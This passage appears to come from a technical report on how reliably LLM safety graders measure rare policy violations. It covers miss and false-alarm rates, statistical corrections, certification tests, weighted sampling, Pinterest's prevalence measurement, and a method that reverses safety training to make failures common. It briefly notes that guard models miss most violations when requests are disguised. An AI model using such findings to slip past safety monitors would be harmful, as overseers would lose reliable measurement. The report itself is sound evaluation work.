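Adding more graders may not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided about as much information as two independent votes, and the best single model did at least as well as the panel.

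Safety graders share errors too. When three of the four graders tested by Schwinn and colleagues misjudged an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, each of the seven guard models missed at least 73% of violations for two of the 21 ways of disguising a request. A majority vote of the seven would also have missed most of these violations. Those two disguises also produced the highest violation rates.

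### The labels that would settle the question

To find out whether a grader misses violations, people must label a random sample of the released outputs it marked safe, without seeing its labels. They must also check the outputs it flagged, so that the operator can compare missed violations with false alarms.

Suppose a grader flags 30 of 3,000 released outputs as violations, and people confirm 20 of the flags. The other 10 are false alarms. If more than 10 of the 2,970 unflagged outputs (0.34%) are violations, the grader misses more violations than it falsely reports. Detecting such a low rate takes many labels.

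The check of GPT-4o-mini comes closest to this test, because people read 100 answers that it had labelled safe. But those answers hadn't passed through a safety filter, and the prompts were meant to elicit harmful answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, one person labelled 185 answers without seeing the grader's labels, but the sample deliberately included extra unsafe answers. Neither check shows what a grader misses among the outputs a filter releases in ordinary use.

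The annotators shouldn't see the filter's risk scores either. The operator should mix flagged and unflagged outputs so that annotators can't guess the grader's verdict from the order. People can still make the same mistakes as a grader. When annotators in Gao's study reviewed 80 answers that had misled the graders, they disagreed on five, and in two of those the annotator who disagreed had made the graders' mistake.

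An operator that uses prediction-powered inference may already have some of the necessary labels. If it drew its human-labelled sample at random from the released outputs, most of that sample will be outputs that the grader labelled safe. The operator can then report how many of those outputs people judged to be violations, alongside the corrected bound.

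## Whether label error rates can be measured when violations are rare

It is hard to collect labels that show whether a grader misses violations or flags outputs that contain none, because a random sample of released outputs contains few violations. At a true violation rate of 1%, a sample of 2,000 outputs contains about 20 violations. Every correction described earlier depends on a sample like this unless the operator assumes values for the error rates.

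### Why false alarms dominate

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. A language model assigns the labels. They rearrange the mixing identity to give the relative error in the measured rate:

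(observed rate − true rate) / true rate = false alarm rate / true rate − (miss rate + false alarm rate).

Misses can lower the measured violation rate by at most 100%, but false alarms can raise it to many times the true rate when violations are rare. For example, suppose a labeller misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-violations. If the true rate is 1%, these errors nearly cancel and the measured rate is almost exactly right. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 90% too high and about half of the flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false alarms, as long as they still catch enough violations.

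### What 2,000 random labels reveal

Suppose people label 2,000 random outputs from a system with a true violation rate of 1%. A grader labels the same outputs, and it misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs. On average, it misses 4 of the 20 violations and wrongly flags about 40 of the 1,980 safe outputs. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 44% for the miss rate and from about 1.4% to 2.7% for the false alarm rate.

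The second interval, for the false alarm rate, is much narrower but adds more uncertainty to the estimated violation rate. If the grader flags 2.78% of a large unlabelled set, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true rate of 1%. That estimate ranges from 1.7% to almost zero across the false alarm rate's interval, but only from 0.85% to 1.4% across the miss rate's. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues base the size of their validation samples on the number of confirmed safe items.

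The miss rate is the main problem only when there are few false alarms. A sample with 100 violations, 20 of them missed, would narrow the miss rate's interval to between 13% and 29%. Finding 100 violations takes about 10,000 labels on randomly sampled items if the true violation rate is 1%, and about 100,000 if it is 0.1%.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or earlier if the gap between model and human labels could be mistaken for a real trend. Checking whether the false alarm rate is below that threshold also takes many human labels. If the measured rate is 1%, people must confirm about 3,000 safe outputs and find no false alarms among them to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. At a measured rate of 0.1%, they would need about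 30,000.

### A grader test that does worse than its own human labels

Suppose the operator wants to certify a 1% limit with this grader, using the 2,000 human labels and 100,000 further outputs labelled only by the grader. The certification test of Feng and colleagues converts a true rate of 1% into a grader rate of 2% + 0.78 × 1%, or 2.78%. Subtracting a margin for chance of 0.54 percentage points gives a critical value of about 2.24%.

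A system with a true violation rate of about 0.3% has a grader rate of 2.24%, so it passes only half the time. This estimate is slightly generous because the margin assumes 20 violations in the human sample. A system this safe would produce only about 6, which makes the miss rate less certain and the margin wider. With the wider margin, the system needs a true rate of about 0.23% to pass half the time.

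The operator could also ignore the grader and apply the exact binomial test to the 2,000 human labels. At a true rate of 1%, 12 or fewer violations occur less than 4% of the time, and 13 or fewer occur more than 6% of the time, so a system passes with up to 12 violations, or 0.6% of the labels. A system with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 80% of the time with the human labels alone, but only about 30% of the time when the grader's 100,000 labels are added.

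The false alarms cause this. In the 2,000 outputs that both tests use, the human test only has to allow for chance variation in the number of violations, which has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.5. The grader test has to subtract the false alarms, whose number has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6.2. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate makes up 90% of the variance behind the margin. The 100,000 grader labels contribute less than 3%, so collecting a million of them would hardly help. If the operator knew both error rates exactly, a system with a true violation rate of 0.89% would pass half the time.

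With a 20% miss rate, the grader test is the better of the two only when the false alarm rate is below roughly 0.4%. Even a grader that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate below about 1%. Feng and colleagues derive a stricter general condition, which applies to very large human samples. For a system with a true rate of 0.6% and a grader with a 20% miss rate, it requires a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

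### How many human labels a grader can save

Basic prediction-powered inference has the same difficulty. Its standard error in this example is 0.33 percentage points by the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues, compared with 0.22 for the human labels alone. PPI++, which gives the grader less weight, lowers the standard error to 0.20, about what 2,600 human labels would give. The grader therefore adds as much precision as about 600 more human labels.

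Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do much better with a random human sample. The most a grader can do is multiply the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. Here ρ is 0.47, which gives a factor of 1.3, however many outputs the grader labels.

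Their main theorem is that the factor is at most 2 if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They are concerned with new models, which may be better than any available grader. In their experiments on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the factor rarely exceeded 2, and only when a leading model graded much weaker ones.

A safety grader can also meet the theorem's condition because violations are rare. A system with a 1% violation rate counts as 99% accurate, so a grader that disagrees with people on 1% or more of outputs can save at most half the human labels. The grader in the example disagrees on 2.2%. Low disagreement isn't enough, since a grader that calls everything safe disagrees on only 1% and saves no labels. To save well over half, a grader needs very few false alarms. For example, a grader with a 10% miss rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate would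 make each human label as useful as about five labels without the grader.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts some bias in exchange for a more precise estimate. It uses the constrained maximum likelihood method described earlier, but computes the range for each error rate from the human sample. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike. A second version, which fits separate error rates for outputs on which the grader is more or less confident, reduced the error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% reduction is roughly what 40% more human labels would achieve.

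The method is better suited to estimating a rate than to certifying a limit. Each range is a 75% interval, so it has about a one in four chance of excluding the true error rate, which would bias the estimate. A low average error doesn't guarantee that unsafe systems rarely pass. The second version may have too little data when violations are rare, since dividing 20 violations among five confidence bands leaves about four in each.

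### Reusing error rates measured on another model

An operator who tests many models might measure the grader's error rates once, on a large human-labeled sample, and reuse them. This would remove most of the uncertainty in the example above, but the Rogan–Gladen correction is then valid only if the grader's error rates are the same on every model's outputs.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when the error rates do depend on the model. For violation labels, the bias in the corrected rate is

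[(change in false alarm rate) × (1 − true rate) − (change in miss rate) × true rate] / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate),

where the changes are from the old model to the new one, and the denominator uses the old model's rates. A weak grader has a small denominator, which magnifies any mismatch. At a denominator of 0.1, the bias is ten times the numerator.

When violations are rare, a change in the grader's false alarm rate between models matters most. Suppose the grader misses 20% of violations from both the old and new models, but wrongly flags 2% of the old model's safe outputs and 1.5% of the new one's, perhaps because the new model writes fewer borderline answers. If the new model's true violation rate is 1.2%, the grader flags 2.44% of its outputs. Correcting that figure with the old model's error rates gives an estimate of 0.57%. An operator who treated those error rates as exact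 would almost always certify the new model for a 1% limit.

Fiedler found errors large enough to reverse a comparison between two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two graders marked the models' answers to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but correcting the results with error rates shared between the models put it 33.0 points behind with one grader and 21.8 points behind with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. PPI++, which used human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

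In that case there was a clear warning, because both graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. On mathematics questions, the graders' measured quality didn't differ clearly between the two models, and the models were almost equally accurate. With shared error rates, Gemma still appeared 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. These results show that a check for differences can miss ones that matter, but they don't show how much error rates vary between models on safety tasks, because these questions had many wrong answers.

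Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before sharing them, and concedes that this uses up part of the saving in labels. When violations are rare, the measurement can take far more labels than sharing the rates would save. To have an 80% chance of detecting the half-point difference in the example, people would need to confirm about 11,000 safe outputs from each model, while certifying the new model directly might take only 2,000 labels.

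### Oversampling the outputs most likely to be violations

When violations are rare, most labels in a uniform random sample go to outputs that are obviously safe. An operator can instead sample likely violations more often, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Dividing each result by that chance corrects for the uneven sampling, so the estimate applies to all outputs.

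Pinterest's design weights each item that users saw on a given day by its number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. A small constant added to the score keeps low-risk items in the sample. The language model then labels about 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with weighting by views alone.

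Because the results are reweighted, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse at separating violations from safe items in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. Relying more heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the interval nearly three times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

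This design doesn't reduce the language model's false alarms, because reweighting restores safe items, and the false alarms among them, to their full share of views. To monitor label errors, Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly retests the language model on items labelled by policy experts. If the measured violation rate rises unexpectedly, Pinterest relabels the same items and has experts check the flags that most influence the estimate. Checking only when the rate rises would be risky, because a model that began to miss a new kind of violation would make the rate appear to fall. The daily human review gives some protection against this.

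People can also label the weighted sample, so that the operator needs neither of the grader's error rates. Suppose a system has a true violation rate of 0.6%, and the grader from the earlier example labels 100,000 of its outputs. It flags 2,468, of which 480 are violations, and misses the other 120 violations. People label 500 of the flagged outputs and 1,500 of the unflagged ones. Each labelled output represents about 5 flagged outputs if it was flagged, and about 65 unflagged outputs if it was not.

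The standard error of the estimate is 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for 2,000 random labels. Matching that precision would take about 6,000 random labels. This saving is larger than the factor of 2 in Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which covers only human labels drawn at random.

The gain largely disappears when the operator needs an exact upper bound. The 1,500 unflagged outputs contain about two missed violations on average, which is too few to show reliably that misses are rare. If people find 97 violations among the flagged outputs and two among the rest, adding the exact bounds for the two groups gives an upper bound of 1.04%. A typical random sample of 2,000, with 12 violations, gives a bound of 0.97%.

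A normal approximation would give a bound of about 0.78% for the weighted sample, but it can fail here as it does in the certification test. In about one sample in six, people find no missed violations, and the approximate bound is then typically around 0.55%, below the true rate. Weighted sampling therefore saves many labels for tracking a rate over time, but few or none in this example for certifying a limit.

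### Auditing safe labels and reviewing every flag

People can measure how many violations the grader missed by auditing a sample of the outputs it labelled safe. If they read 2,000 of these outputs and find no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.15% of the outputs labelled safe are violations. But this audit does not measure false alarms. In the example, an operator who counted every flag as a violation would have a violation rate of 2.5% before adding any misses, so they could never certify a 1% limit.

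Reviewing every flagged output removes the false alarms but, as the previous section showed, not the missed violations. In the example, reviewers would have to read 2,468 flagged outputs, four-fifths of them safe, to confirm 480 violations. The confirmed violation rate would be 0.48%, below the true rate of 0.6%.

Reviewing all the flags and auditing 2,000 other outputs covers both errors but takes about 4,500 labels. If the audit finds two misses, the combined upper bound is about 0.88%. The same number of random labels would typically give 0.83% without a grader. With a false alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 2%, there would be only about 680 flags to review. The total would then be about 2,700 labels, and the combined bound would be slightly lower than the one from 2,700 random labels.

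### Making violations more common

A developer can also change the model so that it breaks the rule more often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) do this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* for failures that safety training has made very rare. In their main example, a model must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failure, which shows only that the rate is probably below 0.15%.

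The method compares the model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverses the change until failures are common. It labels one batch of outputs from this altered model and uses the token probabilities of the failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the change is put back, which lets it extrapolate to the safety-trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, it estimated rates as low as one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly.

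A factor of three may be too wide for a certificate, since a system estimated at 0.5% could be at 1.5%. The method also requires both versions of the model and their full token probabilities, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model available only through an ordinary interface.

Reichherzer and colleagues don't measure label errors, because they define a failure as whatever a fixed judge flags. In the main example, the judge is a program that checks the code for an insecure comparison, so it probably makes few mistakes. With a model as the judge, false alarms could far outnumber such rare failures. Violations from the altered model could help estimate how often a judge misses violations, but they may differ from the ones the original model produces. In some of the coding tests, failures took several forms, and the altered model didn't always reproduce them all.

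### Errors in the human labels

The human labels in the samples above all count as correct, but reviewers raise false alarms too. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, GPT-5.4's false alarm rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's. A false alarm rate can't be negative, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the safe items. The reviewer's rate could be lower on ordinary traffic, which may contain fewer borderline cases.

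Even a much lower rate would matter for a 1% limit. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.5% of safe outputs, a system with a true rate of 0.3% receives about 16 flags in 2,000 labels, 10 of them false. It then has about a four in five chance of failing the test that allows 12 flags. A majority vote of three reviewers reduces false flags but triples the cost. On the same test set, its false alarm rate was 1.9 points lower than a single reviewer's.

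Having an expert recheck only the 16 flagged outputs takes far less work, but again leaves out the violations that reviewers missed. If reviewers miss a fifth of violations and the true violation rate is 1%, about one in 500 of the outputs they call safe is a violation, and an expert would have to reread about 1,500 of those outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
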